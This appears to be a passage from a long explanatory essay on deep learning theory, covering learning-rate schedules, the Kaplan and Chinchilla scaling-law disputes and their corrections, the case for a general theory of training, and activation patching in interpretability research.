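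The critical batch size also depends on how large an increase in loss people will accept. In the study that measured the exponent of 0.558, the formula gives a critical size of about 1.2 million for the run of 10.4 billion tokens. But the researchers counted a batch of 2 million as below the critical size, because it raised the loss by no more than 0.004.

### Lowering the rate at the end

Practitioners rarely keep the learning rate constant throughout training. After warmup, the traditional cosine schedule lowers it smoothly over the whole run, so they must decide the run's length in advance. A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, holds the rate constant after warmup and lowers it only near the end, often over the last fifth of the run. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase, then drops abruptly once the rate starts to fall. In the valley picture, this happens because large steps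 keep the weights swinging between the valley's walls, which keeps the loss high even while training makes progress, and smaller steps let them settle towards the floor.

In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reproduced these curves from a theory that does not involve neural networks. Convex optimization deals with losses shaped like a single bowl, where a straight line between any two points on the surface never passes below it. Theorists had already derived an upper limit on the final loss of stochastic gradient descent for such losses under any schedule. When Schaipp's team plotted this limit for both schedules, the plots closely resembled the loss curves of real language models, including the sudden drop.

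For a run of T steps, the bound is 1/√T times a factor that depends on the schedule. If the learning rate never falls, this factor grows slowly with T. With the best peak rate for each schedule, the factor at 100,000 steps is about 3.6 for a constant learning rate, 2.2 if the rate falls over the last fifth of the run, and 2.0 if it falls steadily from the start.

The theory also predicted that the best peak rate for a steady decline is about twice the best rate for a decline over the last fifth. This held almost exactly in a model with 124 million weights, where switching to the steady decline lowered the loss from 2.966 to 2.954. According to the theory, someone who extends a run to twice its planned length should cut the rate to 0.525 of its old value. Doing so lowered the final loss by about 0.01, as much as training 6% longer would have. In general, the best rate falls as 1/√T, where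 T is the length of the run, so a run four times as long needs half the rate. The cube-root rule that other researchers combine with μP would cut the rate less, to 63% of its old value.

The match is surprising for three reasons. The loss of a neural network is not convex. The theory applies to plain stochastic gradient descent, while most of the experiments used AdamW. Finally, an upper bound describes the worst case, and there is no obvious reason for real training to resemble it. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain the match, but they point to one clue. The sudden drop stands out in the bound only if the gradients don't shrink to zero as training proceeds. They saw the same drop in a convex problem with two variables, so its cause may be much simpler than the structure of neural networks.

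This makes the result hard to place among the degrees of explicitness. Theorists calculated the curve and experiments confirmed it, as with a derived result, but the assumptions behind the calculation are false for networks. Practitioners can't check those assumptions to find out when the prediction will fail, so in practice they have to treat it as a measured regularity.

The bound sometimes fails. Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, found that it ranks cosine ahead of warmup-stable-decay for a model with 720 million weights trained with Muon, although warmup-stable-decay did better. They attribute the error to normalization layers, which make the model's output depend on the direction of many weight tables but not on their length. A step of a given size turns a long table less than a short one. Under plain gradient descent, if a table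 grows 40% longer, the same learning rate and direction of descent turn it only about half as far. The weights grow during the constant phase, so they rotate more slowly even though the learning rate has not changed.

Graldi and colleagues derived a similar bound for rotation, and it gave the right order for both Adam and Muon. They predicted that warmup-stable-decay would do poorly if the lengths could not change, and experiments confirmed this. A schedule designed from the theory beat well-tuned versions of the usual schedules. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) separately found that weight decay, which limits the growth of the weights, strongly affects the best schedule shape.

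### Why sharpness rises, and what the path changes

Theorists can explain why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η much better than they can explain why it rises. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists proofs that it rises in two-layer linear networks and a few other simple models. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves another model exactly and traces the rise to labels that are noisier for some outputs than for others. None of these results quantitatively explains the rise in the networks people use.

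The success of newer optimizers is also only partly explained. Cohen, Damian and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without the average of past gradients. At the edge of stability, the swings enlarge the squared gradients by which RMSProp divides, which keeps its steps close to the largest that the local curvature allows. The swings also steer it towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. When the researchers removed this steering from their equations, the simulated training entered sharper regions and slowed down. For Muon, *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) derives that loss falls faster than under plain gradient descent on a simple memory task, and reports the same pattern in a language model with 100 million weights. The paper does not explain why Muon can also beat AdamW.

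The least clear part is how the path of training affects what a network learns. Two learning rates can produce different networks with equally low training losses, and the central flow describes how their paths separate. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) used the central flow to study which examples a small network treats as similar. At higher learning rates, these similarities agreed better with the correct answers. Removing the curvature penalty weakened the agreement, so the penalty probably caused it. Nobody can yet calculate from the learning rate what a large model will learn differently, so anyone who wants to know still has to train the model and test it.

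## Scaling laws: regularities measured but not explained

A company training one of the largest language models can usually afford only one full run, so it has to decide beforehand how many weights the model will have and how much text to train it on. On a fixed budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Practitioners used to make this choice from experience, and usually trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling. Since 2020 they have been able to calculate the model's size from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many smaller runs.

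### How a scaling law is made

The best-known law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training.

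A computer searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. The search can get stuck on a poor answer, so researchers usually start it from 4,500 combinations of values and keep the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that these starting values are chosen entirely by heuristic, so even this procedure involves some unexplained judgement.

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For each token, every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more operations per weight. The table applies the loss formula to four models that would take roughly the same compute to train, using constants from other researchers' later correction: E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

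| Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.8 trillion | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.014 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.035 | 0.185 | 2.037 |

The best model size lies between the extremes, where a slight increase would lose as much from shorter training as it gains from size. This size is proportional to C^a, with a = β/(α + β), which is 0.51 here. With ten times the computation, the best choice is therefore a little over three times as many weights and tokens.

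The 280-billion-weight model in the table is Gopher, which DeepMind had already trained. To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam and a slightly different mix of text, so the comparison did not isolate the effects of size and training length. There was only one such pair of large runs.

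### Two laws that disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had earlier found, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a law that favored much larger models. The best size grew as C^0.73, where C is the amount of computation, so ten times the computation called for more than five times as many weights but less than twice as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

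This difference in exponents matters a great deal at large budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes Kaplan's rule as N = 0.0000036 × C^0.73. For Chinchilla's budget, this gives about 800 billion weights (the last row of the table), eleven times Chinchilla's size. Companies did not follow the rule that far, but they did favour size over data. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per weight, compared with twenty for Chinchilla.

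Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule was the cause. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its runs, so losses measured partway through came from models whose learning rate had not yet fallen. This explanation was plausible because the loss drops when the learning rate does.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested the suspicion in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing the setup step by step. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million weights on two datasets.

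| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first correction was to count the computation in the layer that turns the network's final numbers into word probabilities, which Kaplan's team had left out. Omitting it hardly matters for a large model, but it accounts for about 90% of the computation in the smallest ones. Kaplan's team also used a warmup that raised every model's learning rate over its first 1.57 billion tokens, although the smallest models should have finished training before then. Small models therefore seemed to need more text than they did, which made the best model size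 appear to grow faster with the compute budget. Finally, all the models used batches of about half a million tokens, which left the small ones only a few hundred training steps. Porian and colleagues instead chose a batch size, a learning rate and Adam's β2 for each model size. The learning-rate decay that Hoffmann's team had blamed made little difference, and the final setup reached an exponent of about 0.5 without it.

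Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to which weights were counted. When they applied Hoffmann's formula to models of the sizes Kaplan had used and left out the embedding weights, the exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. In five tiny models they trained, the exponent was 0.49 with all weights counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

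The two explanations differ partly because Kaplan's team published two exponents. They measured 0.88 at a fixed batch size, then estimated 0.73 for training with suitably small batches. Pearce and Song explain the second figure, while Porian and colleagues start from the first and so have more to explain. When Porian's team kept their tuned settings but went back to Kaplan's counting method and warmup, they got 0.717.

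Kaplan's paper had stated both the counting method and the length of the warmup, but nobody knew then that its advice on model size depended on them. Early laser builders had likewise copied a lead without knowing that its length mattered. The problem was not visible in the data either. In Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's setup, a power law with the wrong exponent accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the best model size (on a logarithmic scale). Two of the mistakes also offset each other in the curve of loss against computation. Poor settings made the small models' losses too high, and leaving a layer out of the count made their computation look too low, so the resulting curve nearly matched the corrected one.

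Porian and colleagues' result has a similar weakness. They tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per weight, the ratio Hoffmann's law predicts, which could have biased the result towards that ratio. They checked their tuning data and judged the effect small. Their models were also much smaller than most of Hoffmann's.

### Correcting the correction

Hoffmann's third method, which used the five-constant formula, was also flawed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. They got α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, whereas Hoffmann's team had reported 0.34 and 0.28.

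Rounding caused part of the difference. The unrounded β was 0.2849, and for a run of 100 billion tokens, rounding it to 0.28 makes the third term of the formula 13% too large. The rest came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The smaller numbers caused the search to stop before it had found the best constants. This was a silent bug, like those in training code, and one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed it.

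Two features of the original results had suggested an error. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20. The reported range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their corrected constants give an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per weight, which agrees with the other methods. The mistake therefore did not affect the advice practitioners took from Chinchilla, but theorists had used the faulty constants in their own work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the original analysis and found that its guidance still held.

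The exponent may still depend on the data. DeepSeek reported 0.578 for OpenWebText2 and attributed the higher value to the quality of the text. Porian's team got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspects that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text because the dataset is small.

### What people do with the laws now

Many companies now deliberately exceed the ratio of 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller model costs less to use, so it can be worth training one for much longer than the law suggests. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times as many as Chinchilla. SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per weight. The law can still estimate how much this choice raises the loss, but the company has to judge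 how heavily people will use the model.

Researchers have also fitted laws for the learning rate and batch size. Kaplan's team used a rule of thumb for most of their runs:

learning rate = 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × ln N

For a model with 100 million weights, the formula gives about 0.0007. It reaches zero at about 12 billion weights and is negative beyond that, so it is clearly a summary of the models they had trained rather than a law of nature. They warned that it fails above 10 billion weights.

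Later laws are power laws instead. *Predictable Scale* (2025) presents its formula, the Step Law, as universal and ready to use without further tuning. In it, the best batch size depends mainly on the amount of data, and the best learning rate depends on both data and model size. Other fitted laws agree only in part. Porian and colleagues' exponent for the best batch size was within 0.05 of DeepSeek's, but the two groups' predicted learning rates differed by a factor of two to three, possibly because they used different weight decay.

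*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the best learning rate varied with model size N as N^−0.54 and with the amount of training data D as D^−0.25, though the effect of data became much weaker with large batches. The first exponent is close to the −0.5 that μP would suggest for models that grow only in width, because μP makes the rate proportional to 1/width and the number of weights grows as the square of the width. The effect of data is weaker than either theory-based rule for longer runs would give with a fixed batch size, where the exponent would be −0.5 under the square-root rule and −0.33 under the cube-root rule.

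*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, shows how much such laws for the learning rate can differ in practice. The AliceAI team fitted a law to models with about 5 and 10 billion weights and compared it with Laguna's, the only explicit learning-rate formula they found in the public reports they reviewed. Both models use Muon. For batches of 33 million tokens, Laguna's formula gives a learning rate of 0.00016. The team doubled this to allow for their different schedule, much as Schaipp's theory would suggest, and got 0.00032. Their own law gives 0.00051, about 60% more. They also found that their result depended strongly on which formula they fitted and which text they used to measure the loss.

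Some disagreement between fitted laws may be harmless. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) calculates how the best settings for a model of fixed size should change with the length of training. It recovers several measured relations, including the square-root rule for batch size. It also finds that when learning rate, batch size and momentum (the averaging of past gradients) can vary together, many different rules work almost equally well, including some in which the best learning rate rises with the amount of data. Two teams could therefore fit conflicting laws for the learning rate and both train good models, but combining one team's learning rate with the other's batch size might not produce a good model.

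### Why nobody can calculate the exponents

Scaling laws are measured regularities that anyone can apply, but no accepted theory explains why the loss falls as a power of the number of weights and the amount of training data, or why the exponents have the values they do. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that without a theory of scaling laws it is "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". They also showed that their laws contradict each other at around a trillion weights, where one law predicts a lower loss than another allows for the amount of training data.

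It is unclear which numbers a theory should predict. Kaplan's exponents for model size and data were 0.076 and 0.095, while the corrected values for Hoffmann's formula are 0.348 and 0.366. Much of the difference comes from the constant term E, which Kaplan's formula lacks. The even split between weights and tokens may be easier to explain, since it requires only that the two exponents be about equal. Theorists have derived it for some simplified models.

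Simon and colleagues list several possible explanations for the exponents. A geometric explanation is that examples vary in a limited number of independent ways, and a larger model or dataset covers this variation more finely. Another is that a task consists of many separate pieces of knowledge, some needed far more often than others, and larger models learn rarer pieces, each of which lowers the loss less. A third is that networks store more features than they can keep separate, and these features interfere with each other less in larger networks. The architecture and the optimizer may also matter. Simon and colleagues note recent progress but conclude that no framework reliably predicts the exponents across realistic settings.

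Most of that progress comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict how fast the loss falls with more data, when model size is not the limit, from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two words weakens with the distance n between them, which they find is roughly as n^−β. (This β is not the one in Hoffmann's formula.) The second is how much easier the next word becomes to predict with more preceding text. The uncertainty that further context could remove shrinks with context length n as n^−γ.

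A model can learn a link between distant words only if the link stands out from chance, and in a dataset of D tokens, chance patterns have a strength of about 1/√D. Setting n^−β equal to 1/√D shows that the model can use words up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the second relation gives

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should therefore remove about 35% of the avoidable loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. Transformers trained on different amounts of each dataset improved at close to the predicted rates, although nobody had adjusted the theory to fit those rates. The loss curves for short and long contexts also roughly fell on a single curve when rescaled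 as the theory predicts.

The prediction still requires training some networks, because nobody can count enough long word sequences to measure γ directly. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated it from the losses of trained networks. Different kinds of network gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context within its reach. This appears to hold for transformers, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks.

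So far the theory covers only the data exponent, on two small datasets where the usable context was a few dozen tokens. In the Wikipedia articles, the links between words weakened at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the shorter range. Large models train on trillions of tokens and can process over 100,000 at a time, so a formula based on the first few dozen tokens of context may not give the right exponent for them.

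## Arguments for and against a general theory of deep learning

Theorists have explained separate aspects of training, such as why sharpness stops rising at 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and how η should shrink as a network widens. In April 2026, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors argued that these explanations are starting to form one theory, which they call learning mechanics.

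### What learning mechanics would describe

Mechanics explains how forces move objects through space. Simon and colleagues' "learning mechanics" would treat training the same way, with gradients as the forces that move a network through the space of possible weights. Physicists can relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without tracking every molecule. Learning mechanics would similarly describe averages and totals, such as the loss, and how they change, without following every weight. It would predict what usually happens, whereas classical learning theory tends to prove limits on the worst case.

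They want a theory that starts from the equations of training, makes numerical predictions that simple experiments can check, and is still simple enough to give insight. It should cover the training process, the features and the final weights in a single account. To be useful, it should greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning, help people design datasets and give safety work a firmer basis. They also want its limits acknowledged, and expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

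They admit that people still find most training methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily work. Imbue, an AI company that funds the research, interviewed Simon and Kunin in *learning mechanics*. When the host asked, for example, how a practitioner would use the edge of stability to choose a learning rate, Simon said this was difficult to answer because so many other things affect the choice.

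### The five lines of evidence

Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Suppose a network must learn to multiply one input by 4 and another, unrelated input by 1. With a single layer, each input has one weight, and both weights close the same fraction of their remaining gap at each step. With two layers and no nonlinear functions, the network multiplies two weights together for each input. If those two weights start equal and the steps are very small, their product w approaches its target s at a rate proportional to

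2w × (s − w)

While w is tiny, it grows about four times as fast for the target of 4 as for the target of 1. If both products start at 0.001, the network has learned less than 1% of the weaker relation when it has learned half of the stronger one. Adding a layer therefore makes the network learn the strongest patterns first, even though the extra layer doesn't let it represent anything new.

In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for how deep linear networks learn, for specially chosen initial weights. Simon and colleagues point out that ordinary networks, like these linear ones, tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. Theorists can solve networks whose features stay fixed during training, but these often need far more data than networks that learn features. Nobody has a general solvable model that both learns features and handles nonlinear functions of the data.

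Infinite limits provide another line of evidence, since μP came from studying infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues suspect that every practical network approximates some ideal infinite one, much as a mesh of small pieces approximates a bending beam in engineering. Larger models would then do better for the same reason that finer meshes do. They call this the discretization hypothesis and would consider it refuted if finite size had a general benefit that people could not get in any other way. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely enough to prove it.

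Researchers have found other simple empirical laws besides scaling laws and the edge of stability. For example, late in the training of an image classifier, the last hidden layer's outputs for each class cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages spread out evenly. Theorists later derived this arrangement for networks trained with cross-entropy loss and a little weight decay.

The paper's fourth line of evidence is progress in understanding hyperparameters, including work on μP and central flows. Once theorists know what a hyperparameter does, they can account for its effect and study the simpler system that remains.

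Different networks often end up alike, which supports the case for a general theory, because if every network were unique, each would need its own. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and as language models improve, they represent things more like image models do. But how much convergence researchers see depends on how they measure similarity, and Kunin warned in the Imbue interview that very different things can look similar in high dimensions.

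The hyperparameter work is the strongest evidence for a general theory, because it already gives correct predictions for networks people use. Scaling laws and the similar representations that different networks learn show only that there are regularities to explain. Simon and colleagues note that physicists measured many laws, including Kepler's and Ohm's, before anyone explained them. These examples have the same weakness as LeCun's list of inventions that preceded their theories, because they include only cases where someone later found an explanation.

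### Decades of effort and very simple models

Researchers have worked for decades without finding a general theory of neural networks, which may mean that none exists. Simon and colleagues reply that today's networks are recent, that experiments now test ideas quickly, and that researchers from physics, mathematics and neuroscience have joined the effort. They add that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is a good answer to the argument from past failure, because earlier theorists did not have today's networks to study. But it gives little reason to expect success, which depends on whether the new theories make accurate predictions.

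*Quick Paper Review*, a forum post, argues that deep learning theory has mainly explained findings that people already knew, and that engineers report it has not helped them with language models. The reviewer makes an exception for μP, but says people could have found its rules by experiment or from toy models.

A derivation from a toy model is still theory, and Simon and colleagues count solvable toy models as progress. Theorists have also made some predictions before the experiments were run, including how far to cut the learning rate for a longer run and how fast the loss falls with more training text. These successes are few, though, and the learning-rate prediction rests on assumptions that are false for neural networks. The evidence on whether engineers use such theories is anecdotal on both sides. Simon told Imbue that μP was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the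 reviewer heard from engineers who had no use for such theories.

A related objection is that theorists can solve only networks far simpler than language models. Telgarsky's slides *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, which cite work up to 2025, give the example of a task where the right answer depends only on whether two particular inputs, out of many, have the same sign. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that a two-layer network can learn this task from fewer examples than a network with frozen features. The proof fails with standard initial weights, or if the answer depends on three inputs instead of two. Telgarsky lists the same comparison as unknown for transformers and other practical networks.

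Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of one part can help before anyone has a theory of the whole. This is already true for hyperparameters. Their other examples include optimizers that theorists helped design and methods for tracing a model's output to its training data. They also cite scaling laws, but experimenters found those without a theory, so they don't support the point. For the rest of a language model, Simon and colleagues hope that understanding the basic parts will eventually be useful.

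### Behaviour and data

People mostly care about what a model does, such as whether it reasons well or deceives its users, and averages over weights seem too remote to explain that. Simon and colleagues propose studying networks at several levels, with learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability (which explains a trained network by its internal parts) as the biology, and the study of behaviour as the psychology.

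This reply concedes most of the objection. *Quick Paper Review* argues that even a successful learning mechanics would fall short of a theory of deep learning, because finding the algorithm that a particular network has learned is not one of its aims. A reader's comment on the review suggests that it could still constrain such explanations. In a brain, each firing neuron must on average set off about one other, or activity would die out or grow into a seizure. Any account of thinking must be consistent with this rule, even though the rule does not reveal what anyone is thinking. The 1/n rule for initial weights limits explanations of networks in a similar way.

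Other researchers think the missing piece is a theory of data. They reason that because many architectures and optimizers work reasonably well, the explanation must lie in the data. Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it.

The exchange below the review supports them. One commenter argued that theory has become sophisticated without helping much with the best language models, which suggests that theorists should look at the data instead. The reviewer answered that researchers had known since 2016 that networks can fit random labels, so any account of why networks do well on new examples had to refer to what they were learning. But the data alone doesn't determine what a network learns. Cagnetta's team derived how fast the loss falls with more text, but they needed an assumption about how networks learn as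 well as measurements of the text.

The reply is therefore sound, but one of the two theories it calls for, a theory of data, barely exists. Kunin told Imbue that theorists sometimes leave the data until last. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a theorist's sympathetic commentary, says that its author has yet to find a satisfying theory of data. The closest its author knows of is work on single-index models, in which the right answer depends on only one direction in the input. The commentary also suggests that predicting scaling exponents would be a good test because each exponent is a single number that has to reflect the data, the architecture and the training method together.

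### If AI finds the theory first

AI systems may understand deep learning before people do, which could make human work on the theory a waste of time. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to suddenly solve the subject on its own, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. The reviewer considers this their weakest reply, largely because of doubts about how useful current theory is.

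The forecast about AI is little more than an opinion, and in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests a model already chose experiments more efficiently than experts did. The argument about oversight is better, but it is only a reason to want a readable theory, which an AI system might discover and explain to people. The objection also doesn't count against the paper's main claim, because a theory that AI discovered would still be a theory.

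In *Position*, a conference paper on how to make AI research more scientific, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) worry that automated research might produce better models faster without producing any theory. People would then have more models whose failures they could not predict.

### Fast-changing methods and local knowledge

Practitioners may also replace a method before anyone has explained it. Telgarsky, paraphrasing his colleague Sivaraman Balakrishnan, tells theorists who analyse existing methods to "accept being left behind", and says theory can also help design new methods. Simon partly disagrees, telling Imbue that this is a good time for theory because people now largely agree on how to train large models.

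How quickly a theory goes out of date depends on what it is about. The rule for the variance of initial weights follows from adding up many random terms, and it has outlasted most of the networks people first used it on. Explanations of batch normalization concern a method that transformers mostly don't use. Even μP needed a new derivation when researchers held the lengths of a transformer's weights and signals constant. A theory about gradients and sums should last longer than one about a particular method, but it will leave more for practitioners to work out in each new case.

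Some know-how concerns particular hardware, code or data, and a general theory would not cover it. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* says that theorists can ignore how a computer carries out gradient descent, because it does not meaningfully affect training. The rounding faults described earlier are counterexamples, because they can destroy a network in one step or stop most of its weights from changing.

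Theorists could add rounding to their equations, but not the data-loading fault that slowed Hugging Face's training run, because that fault belonged to one program. An engineer has to discover it or hear about it from someone else. Hardware also influences which networks exist for a theory to explain. Telgarsky notes that the transformer suits modern processors and links this to the "hardware lottery", in which a design succeeds partly because it fits the available chips.

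A general theory could still help people notice faults in particular programs. For example, an untrained ten-class network should start with a loss of about 2.30. Because this calculation doesn't depend on any particular program, it can reveal mistakes in many of them. A theory that predicted the whole loss curve would expose more mistakes, though someone would still have to find the faulty line of code.

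### Studying how behaviour forms

Two papers at the same 2026 conference propose changes that researchers could make to how they work without waiting for a general theory. Biderman and colleagues object to leaving a problem in place and correcting it afterwards, which film-makers call "fixing it in post". For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model biased.

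Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a behaviour developed during training. They would measure progress by whether people can predict a property before a run ends, then change the run to avoid it, and eventually design a run that produces the property they want. Even some simple design problems remain unsolved. For example, no known training method makes an image generator draw women in each profession as often as they actually work in it, and matching that proportion in the training images is not enough. Biderman and colleagues also warn that people could predict or design successfully without being able to explain the result, because they could predict by fitting a curve to earlier runs or find a good design by trying enough combinations.

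This approach would force researchers to state choices they now make by habit. Researchers who average results over random seeds treat the differences between seeds as noise, although networks that differ only in their seed can use different internal mechanisms. Those who study models trained on at least 90% English text often describe the results as facts about language models in general. Researchers who ask which training examples caused a behaviour may want to know either what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, or how each example affected this particular run. The answers differ because examples seen later in training have more influence.

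Biderman and colleagues' best example concerns memorisation. The researchers who built Pythia, a set of open language models, predicted before their experiments that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw later in training. Their first experiments found no such effect, but later studies with better methods did. Biderman and colleagues praise the researchers for refining their methods instead of abandoning the idea. But researchers who changed their methods until they got the result they wanted would leave a similar record. This is the experimenter's regress again. Readers can tell the difference only if the researchers justify each refinement without relying on its result.

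### Testing ideas by their signs

*Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues that researchers care too much about benchmark scores and about theorems for idealised networks. It proposes that a paper should instead start from an idea about how networks work, state an observable sign that the idea predicts in a modern model, and describe an experiment to detect it. Authors would have to state where the idea applies, what they will measure, what pattern they expect and where that pattern should disappear. They would also include a negative control, a case in which the idea predicts no effect.

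Diaz-Rodriguez illustrates this with an invented study. Analysis of a single attention layer suggests that a language model sticks more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. If so, the similarity between the prompt and the model's continuation should rise with the prompt's length, and a flat or falling trend would refute the idea. The experiment uses passages of 10 to 200 tokens from 200 private documents. A simple recurrent network, an older design without attention, serves as the negative control and should not show the trend.

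The prediction is clear, but the control is weak. A longer prompt gives any competent language model more information about the topic, so the trend could appear for reasons unrelated to attention. A simple recurrent network might not show the trend just because it writes badly. A better control would be a model that writes well without attention, perhaps a large version of Mamba.

The method would have helped with batch normalization, because the technique's inventors would have had to specify which shifts in a layer's inputs mattered and predict what would happen if someone reintroduced them. It also resembles what Ali Rahimi wanted during the alchemy dispute. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi described the problem as one of teaching, because the field's work looks like magic to newcomers.

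Critics may object that researchers can unconsciously adjust a specially designed experiment until it confirms their idea, while a benchmark is the same for everyone. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that explicit predictions and negative controls can make such experiments at least as rigorous as benchmarks. Benchmark comparisons can also mislead, since several optimizers looked much faster than AdamW only because researchers had tuned AdamW badly. But a prediction protects against unconscious adjustment only if researchers write it down before they see the results.

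Diaz-Rodriguez also says that reviewers should not demand large models when a small experiment shows an effect with the predicted sign, partly because few researchers can afford large ones. That is reasonable for an idea about small networks but riskier for one about all networks, since problems specific to small models helped distort the advice Kaplan's team gave about large ones.

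## Judgement and unstated assumptions in interpretability research

People who train a network can check their work against the test loss, but people who try to explain how a trained network works have no comparable measure, because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Mechanistic interpretability therefore relies even more on judgement than training does, and its mistakes can go unnoticed for longer. Since 2023, several studies have found that convincing explanations were wrong, or that very different explanations fitted the evidence about equally well.

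### Activation patching

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, meaning the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. One of their main tools is activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute as it processes an input. To patch them, a researcher saves some activations from one run, copies them into a run on a different input, and sees how the output changes.

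*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose a researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model then outputs "Paris", that component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

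*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes a common way to measure the effect. It uses logits, the scores that a model gives possible next words before it converts them to probabilities. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, which it completes correctly, and on a corrupted prompt, which leads it to a wrong answer. They then copy a clean activation into the corrupted run and see how far the right answer's lead over the wrong one recovers. Suppose the lead is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.4 after patching. The normalized effect is

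(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.4 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.6

so this component restores 60% of the difference. The arithmetic is simple, but the researcher has to make several choices to get the numbers and interpret them.

The contrasting prompt determines what the experiment can find. When a researcher replaces one landmark with another, any component that detects that a city name comes next behaves almost the same in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. Replacing the landmark with random noise might show that the same component is important. Both results can be correct because the two experiments test different things.

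The researcher must also decide what to patch, which could be a whole layer, one attention head or a single direction within a layer, at one word or at all of them. A large patch may include unrelated information, and a small one may miss something that the network spreads over several parts. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run instead tests whether the model needs the component. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which backup components took over when researchers disabled the usual ones, so this test can miss important parts.

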